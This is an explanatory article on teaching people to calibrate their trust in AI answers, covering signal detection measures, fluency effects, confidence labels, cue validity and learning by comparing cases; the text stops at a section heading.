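# Teaching people when to trust AI by comparing cases

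## What it means to trust an AI system the right amount

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to how well the machine performs. The idea comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers, and it now applies to chatbots and search summaries. Users can err by acting on false answers or by rejecting true ones, and a lesson that reduces one error can easily increase the other. Having learners compare cases side by side is one of several ways to teach calibration.

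It can be hard to know when to trust an AI system's answer. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald in 2026, gives the opening date as 11 May 1986. Google's system may write a new response to each query, so the same question asked twice within seconds can get one right answer and one wrong one. If a user asked about the museum twice and got 1987 and then 1986, both stated with the same confidence, the links under the 1987 answer would not show which was right. One led to a Facebook page that gave no opening date, one to a travel blog with inexact information, and one to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

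Most people ask once and see only one of the two answers. They can judge it by its fluency, meaning how smooth, clear and confident it sounds. But fluency is a poor guide because true and false answers can both be fluent, as *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out.

### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the machine offers. People usually rely more on machines they trust more, but not always. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate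 Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

A system's reliability is how often it answers a given kind of question correctly. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with reliability. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

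With a system that answers questions, each answer is right or wrong and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four outcomes:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but experimenters test for both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI. That count combines the two cells in the left-hand column of the table. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found the same weakness in several common measures, including agreement with the AI and ratings of trust. A person can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to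 agree with them. Experimenters need a separate rate for each row of the table. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with lawyers' use of AI, names both rates: how often the user accepts correct output and how often the user catches incorrect output.

Even those rates include cases where the person didn't judge the AI at all, such as when someone who already knew that the museum opened in 1986 accepts the correct answer. Most of the reviewed experiments therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's, and then let the person revise.

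*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) argues that calibrated trust is fundamentally a learning problem, since users need a reasonably accurate picture of where a system succeeds and fails. Structured comparison is one way to teach this. Learners study two or more cases side by side and say how they are alike or different, which in other subjects often helps them see the underlying principle. The museum answers suggest why someone might try it here. A learner who sees only the 1987 answer is likely to notice its polish, but one who sees both answers and knows which is wrong has to look for some other difference, perhaps in the sources or the sort of question, because both are equally polished.

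### Getting better at judging, or just more suspicious

If a user accepts fewer wrong answers after a lesson, they may have learnt to spot them, or they may now doubt every answer and reject more of the correct ones too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study how people catch AI errors, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied its formulas to people deciding whether to take AI advice.

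Let H be the share of correct answers that the user accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(28%) is about −0.58. The theory behind the formulas assumes that every answer gives the user some impression of how likely it is to be right. Impressions of correct answers form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong answers form another with the same spread. The distance between the two peaks is d′, the user's discrimination. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The user accepts every answer whose impression is above some cut-off, and c gives the position of that cut-off. Response bias is the user's general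 leaning towards accepting answers (negative c) or rejecting them (positive c), whatever their quality.

Suppose a user accepts 80% of an AI's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Discrimination (d′), the difference between the z-scores of those two rates, is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. After a bare warning that AI makes mistakes, the user accepts 60% of correct answers and 28% of wrong ones. Over-reliance has nearly halved, but d′ is 0.25 + 0.58, still about 0.84, because the warning has only moved the user's cut-off for accepting an answer. Useful training would reduce acceptance of wrong answers to 28% while keeping acceptance of correct ones at 80%, which would raise d′ to about 1.42.

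How much a user's accuracy improves from accepting more of an AI's correct answers, or fewer of its wrong ones, depends on how reliable the AI is. If a share r of the AI's answers are correct, and the user accepts a share H of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, then the share of the user's verdicts that are right is r × H + (1 − r) × (1 − F). The first term is the correct answers accepted, and the second is the wrong answers rejected.

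| User | H | F | d′ | c | Verdicts right if the AI is right 75% of the time | Verdicts right if the AI is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| After a bare warning | 60% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 63% | 60.4% |
| After useful training | 80% | 28% | 1.42 | −0.13 | 78% | 79.8% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | none | – | 75% | 97% |

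When the AI is right three times in four, the warning lowers the user's accuracy by almost ten points. The training raises it, but only to three points above what the user would get by accepting every answer. A study that measured only agreement would have missed this difference. The user agrees with 72.5% of answers at the start, 52% after the warning and 67% after the training, so both lessons would seem only to reduce reliance.

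Real users can resemble the first row. Participants in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) judged correct answers from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) correctly about 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the length of the answer. They judged wrong answers correctly only 25% to 54% of the time, so they accepted roughly half to three-quarters of them. Discrimination can even fall below zero. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.33. The experimenters attributed this reversal to their deliberate choice of questions that most people get wrong, so the result doesn't estimate everyday performance. It does show that on some questions the wrong answer seems more plausible than the correct one, and users'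 judgments are worse than chance.

People do not always trust AI too much. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, and looked only at cases where the person's own view first differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means that people were weak at telling right answers from wrong ones and strongly inclined to reject both. The rates are not comparable with those in the invented example, which cover all answers, including those the user agreed with from the start.

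*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people on the use of language models for health information. Some people saw only a generic disclaimer, while others worked through cards describing particular risks, in some versions with an explanation of how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the AI. This fits the idea that warnings can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment cannot confirm that idea, because it measured attitudes, not people's judgments of right and wrong answers, which are needed to calculate d′.

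### When errors are rare

The last column of the table weakens the case for training users. When the AI is right 97% of the time, a user who accepts everything gives the right verdict 97% of the time, and no other user reaches 80%. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 are wrong. The trained user catches about 22 of them, against 15 before training, but also rejects 194 correct answers. The benefit of training is the fall in F multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. With the weaker AI, that is 22 points times 25%, or 5.5 points, and with the stronger AI it is 22 points times 3%, or less than one point. If the trained user's habits stay fixed, accepting everything gives more right verdicts than the trained user does once the AI is right more than about 78% of the time.

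The comparison assumes that the user keeps rejecting a fifth of correct answers even from a system that is nearly always right. A sensible user would accept more and reject only the answers that look worst. This changes the figures a good deal for the weaker AI. With the best possible cut-off for accepting answers, training raises the share of right verdicts from 76.5% to 81.7% when the AI is right 75% of the time. When the AI is right 97% of the time, the trained user's best possible score is 97.05%, about one more right verdict in 2,000 than the user would get by accepting every answer.

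When accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, discrimination (telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones) is worth teaching for the kinds of question on which the AI fails fairly often. Where it almost never fails, users do better to lean towards accepting, and a lesson that makes them warier will probably lower their accuracy. (If the AI is nearly always wrong, the best policy is to reject everything.) In Berger and colleagues' data, for example, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while unaided people managed 51%, barely better than guessing. People in that task did have poor discrimination, but they could have gained much of the missing accuracy by accepting more of the advice.

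Rare errors are also harder to catch, because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears (the *prevalence effect*). In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed fewer targets, and raised more false alarms, as the targets became more common. A shift in response bias, meaning how readily people report a target, would produce this pattern. If the same thing happens with AI answers, which is an inference from image labelling, then a user who accepts 28% of wrong answers in a training session full of errors will accept more than 28% in daily use, where errors are rarer. Leaning towards acceptance gives more correct verdicts when most answers are right, but it becomes a serious problem when a single missed error does serious harm.

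### When mistakes cost different amounts

So far a wrongly accepted answer has counted the same as a wrongly rejected one, but the two rarely do equal harm. Rejecting a correct answer may mean a minute spent looking it up, while accepting a wrong one may mean the wrong dose of a medicine. Suppose that, with the 97% system, each accepted error does 50 times as much harm as each rejected correct answer. Per 1,000 answers, accepting everything then leads to 1,500 units of harm, compared with 944 for the untrained user, 808 for the warned user and 614 for the trained user. The earlier order is reversed, and even the bare warning now helps. At these rates, the trained user does better than someone who accepts everything once an accepted error is about nine times as harmful as a rejected correct answer. The warning is better than leaving the user alone only once the ratio reaches about 29.

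One kind of error can also matter more than the other within a single task. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) treats always accepting the AI's recommendation as one legitimate policy among several, and allows a separate confidence threshold for each kind of result. A user who fears missing a positive may accept the AI's positive results at low confidence but its negative results only at high confidence.

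Besides accepting or rejecting an AI's answer, users can check it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models when checking is worthwhile, assuming that the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent looking. The AI's error rate must exceed a break-even rate, which is the average time it takes to find an error, divided by the difference between the time it takes to undo the error later and the time it takes to repair it on the spot. If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo later, the break-even rate is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If it takes only one hour to undo later, the rate is 10%. The same system, wrong 3% of the time, is therefore worth checking in the first situation but not in the second.

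Lijo's model also suggests that when the AI's true error rate is uncertain, it is better to be slightly too suspicious, at least in work where missed errors are frequent and serious. With these figures, and as long as errors are common enough that everyone keeps checking, a user who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the harm from missed errors. A user who overestimates it tenfold loses about seven. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so for human users it remains a prediction.

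### Trust in a system and trust in an answer

A person can trust ChatGPT as a whole or trust a particular answer it gives, and trust can be well calibrated at one of these levels and useless at the other. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate trust, distinguishes four levels, which are trust in a single decision, in a type of interaction, in a type of AI and in AI in general. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish trust in the system from trust in its individual answers.

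Someone who knows that a system is right 75% of the time and gives every answer 75% trust is perfectly calibrated overall, but has no discrimination, because they trust correct and wrong answers equally. Accepting three in four answers at random doesn't help. They would then accept 75% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones (H = F = 75%), and 62.5% of their verdicts would be right, compared with 75% if they accepted everything. Overall calibration can help a user decide whether to accept or reject answers by default, but not which particular answers to reject.

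Lee and See define *resolution* as how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. *Functional specificity* is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of a machine rather than to the whole machine, and *temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. For AI answers, functional specificity would mean varying trust by the kind of question, a level between the whole system and the single answer.

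Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI is right 95% of the time on two-thirds of a user's questions and 35% of the time on the other third. Its overall reliability is again 75%. A user who knows this, accepts every answer of the first kind and rejects every answer of the second will judge 85% of the answers correctly, with an H of 84%, an F of 13% and a d′ of about 2.1. This user does much better than the trained user in the earlier example, and only has to recognise which kind of question they have asked, without judging individual answers from their wording. The split is unusually clean, but the direction of the result agrees with a review of experiments by Blanchard and colleagues. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, on limited evidence.

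Users already adjust their trust to the situation, though not always in line with the system's reliability. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, one of whom put their trust in ChatGPT at 100% when a mistake would be acceptable and at "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. This makes sense as a description of reliance, because a person can hold the same belief about the system but set a stricter cut-off for acting on it. Taken literally, it is a confusion, because ChatGPT does not become less reliable when more is at stake. The distinction matters to a teacher because a person who is too ready to act needs to think about the consequences of a mistake, while a person with a false belief about reliability needs to see evidence.

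That evidence is hard for one user to gather. Lijo calculates that someone who wants 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.85% has to check 352 answers of one kind and find them all correct. Published tests help, but they go out of date quickly, and their questions are not the user's own. The AI company Oumi found Google's AI Overviews accurate on 85% of 4,326 test searches in October 2025 and on 91% in February 2026, after Google had changed the underlying model. (Google called the analysis flawed, saying the test contained errors and did not reflect what people search for.) A user who still relied on the October figure in February would have trusted the system slightly too little. Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, so individual answers became harder to check even as the system became more reliable.

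## Why fluent answers are mistaken for reliable ones

People are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*, and Schwarz (2018) argues in *Of Fluency, Beauty, and Truth* that it probably sways judgments even when it comes from something incidental, such as a clear typeface. Calling an AI's answer fluent describes its wording rather than the reader's experience. Smooth, confident wording usually makes an answer easy to read, but so do clear print and having come across the claim before.

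The first experiments tested repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. One false statement was that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial. People grew surer that the statements repeated in every session were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the other statements stayed the same.

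Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but people may also remember seeing it and take that as support. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, therefore varied only the print. They showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to see on a white background. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance and the clearer ones true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

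Later work supports the effect of repetition much better than the effect of easy-to-read print. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised belief by about 0.37 standard deviations, after correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. Wording is closer than repetition or print to what a chatbot offers. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists an experiment in which readers judged rhyming aphorisms more accurate than versions without the rhyme. These findings make it plausible that polished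 wording helps an AI's answer seem true, but only experiments with AI answers can show whether it does.

### Why the shortcut works better with people

Believing what is easy to take in can be reasonable, because claims that fit what a person already knows, or that many people repeat, are easier to process and are true more often than others. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) uses Bayes' theorem to work out whether this habit reliably leads to true beliefs. On that approach, the answer depends on the surroundings, and familiarity is a good guide only where people mostly repeat true things rather than rumours.

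People seem to learn whether fluency signals truth or falsehood. *Reversing the Truth Effect* describes an experiment with a learning phase that changed the usual link between fluency and truth. Afterwards, participants treated fluency as a sign of falsehood. In a further experiment, people who had learnt that clearly printed statements tended to be false also became less likely to believe repeated ones.

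Listeners have an extra reason to notice how smoothly a person speaks, because someone who doesn't know a subject tends to hesitate, hedge or run out of detail. Sounding like an expert on a museum's history, for example, usually takes some knowledge of the museum. Practised liars and salespeople are exceptions, but in ordinary conversation fluency is a fairly good sign of knowledge.

Fluency is a poor guide to whether a language model's answer is reliable. A model learns to write by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Every sentence gives it practice in grammar and tone, but only a handful may give the year Bob Marley's house became a museum. A model that has not learnt the year can still write a smooth sentence with a plausible year in it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) suggests two further causes. Developers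 tune models towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters like long, detailed ones. Also, once a model has produced an answer, the text most likely to follow supports it, so the explanation sounds assertive even if the answer was close to a guess.

### Cue validity and cue use

Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) apply to fluency a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In it, people judge something they cannot observe, such as whether a statement is true, from visible signs (*cues*) that go with it more or less closely. How well a cue predicts correctness and how much a person relies on it are separate quantities:

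cue validity = P(correct | cue) − P(correct | no cue)

cue use = P(accepted | cue) − P(accepted | no cue)

The first is the share of answers with the cue that are correct, minus the share of answers without it that are correct. The second, cue use, is the share of answers with the cue that the user accepts, minus the share of answers without it that the user accepts. If an experiment measures trust with ratings instead of acceptance, cue use is the average rating of answers with the cue minus the average rating of answers without it.

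Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, half of them polished and half plain:

| | Answers | Correct | Accepted by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Polished** | 500 | 76% | 90% |
| **Plain** | 500 | 74% | 40% |
| **Difference** | | 2 points (validity) | 50 points (use) |

This user relies heavily on polish, which tells them almost nothing about whether an answer is correct. They accept 490 of the 750 correct answers (65.3%) and 160 of the 250 wrong ones (64%), so their ability to tell the two apart, measured as d′, is only about 0.04. Overall, 58% of their verdicts are right. Accepting 65% of the answers at random would give 57.5%, so judging by polish adds only five right verdicts in 1,000. Accepting every answer would give 75%.

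### What makes people believe a language model's answer

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and the explanation it wrote by default, then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that varied widely in difficulty for the models, which answered only 50% to 63% correctly.

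The main measure was how often a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and participants scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, the probability a model computes for its own answer, scored 75% to 78% on the same test. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.4 for the participants and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. Participants never saw the models' probabilities, and the wording of the answers conveyed very little of them. On the exam questions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

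The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the explanations' stated confidence and length. Each began with a phrase like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations had 64 to 115 words and the medium ones 24 to 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. The researchers spread the nine styles evenly over the questions, so neither length nor stated confidence indicated whether an answer was right. People still trusted answers more with each step up in confidence or length. The longest explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked 54% of pairs correctly with the longest explanations and 57% with the shortest.

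Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed the ratings, keeping only those where the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, "I am not sure" came with answers in which the model had low internal confidence. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with all three models, without any training, because the cue they already used had become valid. Because this simulation used existing ratings, it does not show how people would do with a system that always worked this way. On the exam questions, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate, since people who doubted a wrong answer still had to find the right one themselves.

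Explanations have a similar effect to length. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered hard yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from an invented model called Theta. The experimenters attached explanations to right and wrong answers equally often, so the cue's validity was again zero. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Average cue use was about 8 points. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their final answers, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and by nearly 0.6 when it was wrong.

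Other studies have found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with a model's help were, on average, more than 60% confident in the judgments they got wrong.

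The evidence on conversational style is weaker. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident than others even when their accuracy was low. Several of them thought the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". But besides being conversational, a chatbot gives one answer where a search gives a page of competing ones, and that alone could make people more confident.

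### Confidence labels

Some systems show a label or percentage for how confident the AI is in each answer. The label is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the labels are poorly calibrated. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the suggestion on eight puzzles (high confidence when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

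The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 points when its confidence label fitted, but by only 2 points when the label was the wrong way round. Most of the loss seems to have come from good advice with a low-confidence label. For people who had started with a wrong answer, Fregosi and colleagues calculated the ratio of rejections to acceptances of correct advice. It was 0.54 when the label fitted and 6.29 when it did not, and anything above 1 means that rejection was more common. A similar ratio for people who abandoned a right answer after wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46.

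Among the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was right for eight and wrong for seven. That is little better than chance, but people relied on the labels throughout. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the seven with reversed labels may have been easier or harder than the other eight. Every suggestion had a label, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better without one.

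Fregosi and colleagues noticed that participants rated the advice slightly more useful when the label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and took this as a hint that people sensed the mismatch. More direct evidence suggests that they usually don't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence scores averaged 70% for one group, 80% for another and 60% for a third. After ten practice photos without feedback, participants said whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or about right. Only 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI and 28.6% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, fewer than the one in three expected from random guessing.

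It was close to impossible for participants to notice that the scores were miscalibrated. Without feedback, they could compare the AI only with their own guesses, and people working alone got just 65% of the photos right. Even with feedback, ten photos would be too few. An AI that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time, so seven correct answers would be only weak evidence against 80% accuracy. Miscalibration still made the AI's help less useful. It raised accuracy by 11.9 points with well-calibrated scores, but by only 7.2 with inflated scores and 6.5 with deflated ones.

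In a second experiment with 126 more people, Li and colleagues told participants how the AI's confidence scores were wrong and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters recognised the problem, but their accuracy improved no more than it had in the first experiment. They also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before. With the overconfident AI, they followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, like the user who becomes warier after a bare warning. Longer practice may work better, since participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learnt over many trials to correct for misleading confidence scores, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

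Studies differ on how much an AI's stated confidence sways people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's stated certainty accounted for about 12% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how confident people were in their decisions, and whether the advice was correct accounted for 3%. The differences in confidence were small, at most 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions together with an AI, its confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, and the quality of the explanation mattered a good deal.

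### Signs that do predict correctness

The sources behind an answer are the best-tested candidate for a cue to reliability, though users can learn little from the presence of links alone. In the Theta experiment, links appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so their presence did not indicate whether an answer was right. Some participants still took links as a sign of credibility, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no links. The linked pages did help, because they were real and mostly accurate. With links and no explanation, people agreed with 73.4% of correct answers and 68.2% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.15, compared with −0.33 when they had neither.

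Most of that improvement probably came from the people who opened the links. When participants opened at least one, they accepted 81.7% of correct answers and rejected 37% of wrong ones, a d′ of nearly 0.6. When they had links but opened none, they accepted 74.8% of correct answers and rejected 24.2% of wrong ones, a d′ of about zero. Participants chose for themselves whether to click, so careful people may account for part of the gap. They spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 when they did not, and 189 of the 308 never clicked.

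With real systems, links that don't fully support an answer may be a weaker sign that it is wrong than they were for Theta. In the February 2026 test of Google's AI Overviews, 56% of correct answers had links that did not fully support them.

A contradiction in an AI's explanation is another useful sign that its answer may be wrong. One of Theta's explanations said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did. Of the 21 answers with consistent explanations, 12 (57%) were right. People gave contradictions too little weight, still agreeing with 69.7% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Such contradictions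 are rare, and three explanations are too few to show how well the sign works in general.

An AI can also contradict itself when a user asks the same question twice. If it says 1987 and then 1986, at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because an AI can make the same mistake every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 questions an AI always gets 600 right and always gives the same wrong answer to 100. On the other 300 it is right half the time, and when it is wrong it gives a different wrong answer each time. Its reliability is 75%. If a user asks every question twice, the two answers will agree on 775 questions, and the first answer will be right on 675 of those, or 87%. Where the answers disagree, the first is right only 33% of the time. The difference, 54 points, is the validity of agreement. A user who accepts the first answer only when the second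 agrees with it will judge correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 75% for accepting everything. Asking more times would not catch the 100 repeated mistakes.

The kind of question can be an even more valid cue. In the earlier example, the AI was right on 95% of one kind of question and 35% of another, so the cue's validity is 60 percentage points. But nothing on the screen shows which kinds of question the AI gets wrong, so the user has to learn that elsewhere, and learn it again when the system changes.

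Cue validity limits what any training can achieve. Suppose that everything a user can see, including the wording, length, links and topic, is equally common among correct and wrong answers. The user's decisions can depend only on what they see and on chance, so they will accept the same share of correct answers (H) as of wrong ones (F), and d′ will be zero however good the lesson was. This holds only if the signs are uninformative in combination as well as individually. Confident wording might go with right answers in arithmetic and wrong ones in local history, which would make it useless on its own but useful to someone who also considers the topic. What the user already knows about the subject also counts as a sign.

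People can't improve much by making better use of a sign that has very little validity. In the example of the polished and plain answers, someone judging by polish alone could do no better than accept every polished answer and reject every plain one, which gives a d′ of about 0.07. Teaching the user in the example to ignore polish would reduce their d′ from 0.04 to zero. They might still gain by accepting more answers, but they would be no better at telling which ones were wrong. To improve that, the lesson would have to teach them to use a sign with real validity or, if there is none on the screen, a way of getting one, such as opening a link or asking again.

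## How comparing cases builds a general schema

Users can recognize when an AI is likely to be wrong from signs such as the kind of question, but only if they see past the details of the answers they studied. Someone who learns that Google's system got the date of the Bob Marley museum wrong may draw a conclusion about museums or Jamaica, or none at all. Learners in other subjects have the same difficulty seeing the general lesson in an example they understand. Psychologists have studied the problem since about 1980, first with stories and puzzles and later with business negotiations. One of their better-tested remedies is to have learners compare two examples.

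The best-known puzzle is the psychologist Karl Duncker's radiation problem. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour that no surgeon can remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weaker rays would harm neither. The answer is to send weak rays from several directions at once, so that they add up to full strength only at the tumour.

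Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had people read a military story with the same solution before they tried the puzzle. A general wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the dictator has laid mines on them that only a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

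Pedone et al. (2001) give approximate solution rates for Gick and Holyoak's early experiments. About 10% of people solved the radiation problem without any story, and about 30% solved it after reading the fortress story. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, roughly another 50% solved it. So about 80% of readers could apply the story to the tumour, but most of them didn't think to until they got the hint. A lesson about AI could fail in the same way. A person who can explain in class why the 1987 answer was suspect may not think of that explanation when they ask a chatbot about something else.

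### From two stories to one pattern

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) describes five steps by which a comparison could make a lesson easier to recall. Suppose a student reads the fortress story and then another that Gick and Holyoak also used. In the second, a woodshed beside a lake is on fire. The neighbours have only small buckets, and the heat evaporates each bucketful before it reaches the wood. A fire chief has everyone fill a bucket, stand in a circle around the shed and throw at the same moment, which puts out the fire.

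1. The student gets a prompt to compare, such as "How are these two stories alike?" Some prompts are this general, while others point to the details that matter.
2. The student searches for common features. Some are surface features, meaning the topic and details of a case. Both stories have a leader and a happy ending, for instance. Others are structural features, the relations that make the solution work. Surface features can mislead. Children who compare a bicycle with a tricycle may notice the circles and metal frames, and decide that eyeglasses are the same kind of thing when the intended match is a skateboard.
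3. The student aligns the two stories, matching whatever plays the same role in each. The army goes with the water and the fortress with the fire. The obstacles don't match at first, because the general's force is too big for any one road and the neighbours' buckets are too small. They match once the student describes both more generally, as a full force that cannot arrive by a single route.
4. The student drops the details that belong to only one story, such as the mines and the lake. What remains is a schema, a general pattern without the particulars of the cases it came from.
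5. The student stores the schema, and a later case can call it up. The radiation problem has no soldiers or buckets in it, so a person who searches their memory for something about tumours will find neither story. The schema contains nothing that clashes with rays and tissue, so it should come to mind more easily.

| Role | Fortress | Fire | Tumour | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Capture the fortress | Put out the fire | Destroy the tumour | Overcome a target |
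| **Force** | The army | The water | The rays | A large force |
| **Obstacle** | Mines explode under a large group | Nobody has a big enough container | Strong rays kill healthy tissue | The full force cannot take one route |
| **Solution** | Small groups arrive by different roads | A circle of people throw together | Weak rays meet at the tumour | Small forces converge from several directions |

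A teacher might compare two fluent mistakes by an AI, such as a wrong date for a museum and a wrong date for the opening of a village library. The museum and the library are surface features. In both cases, someone asked for an exact detail that few web pages state, and the AI answered confidently anyway. A learner could then recognize the same pattern in a question about a minor footballer's birthday. This example is invented, and the pattern would be worth learning only if the AI did fail more often on such details.

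### Structure-mapping and a rival account

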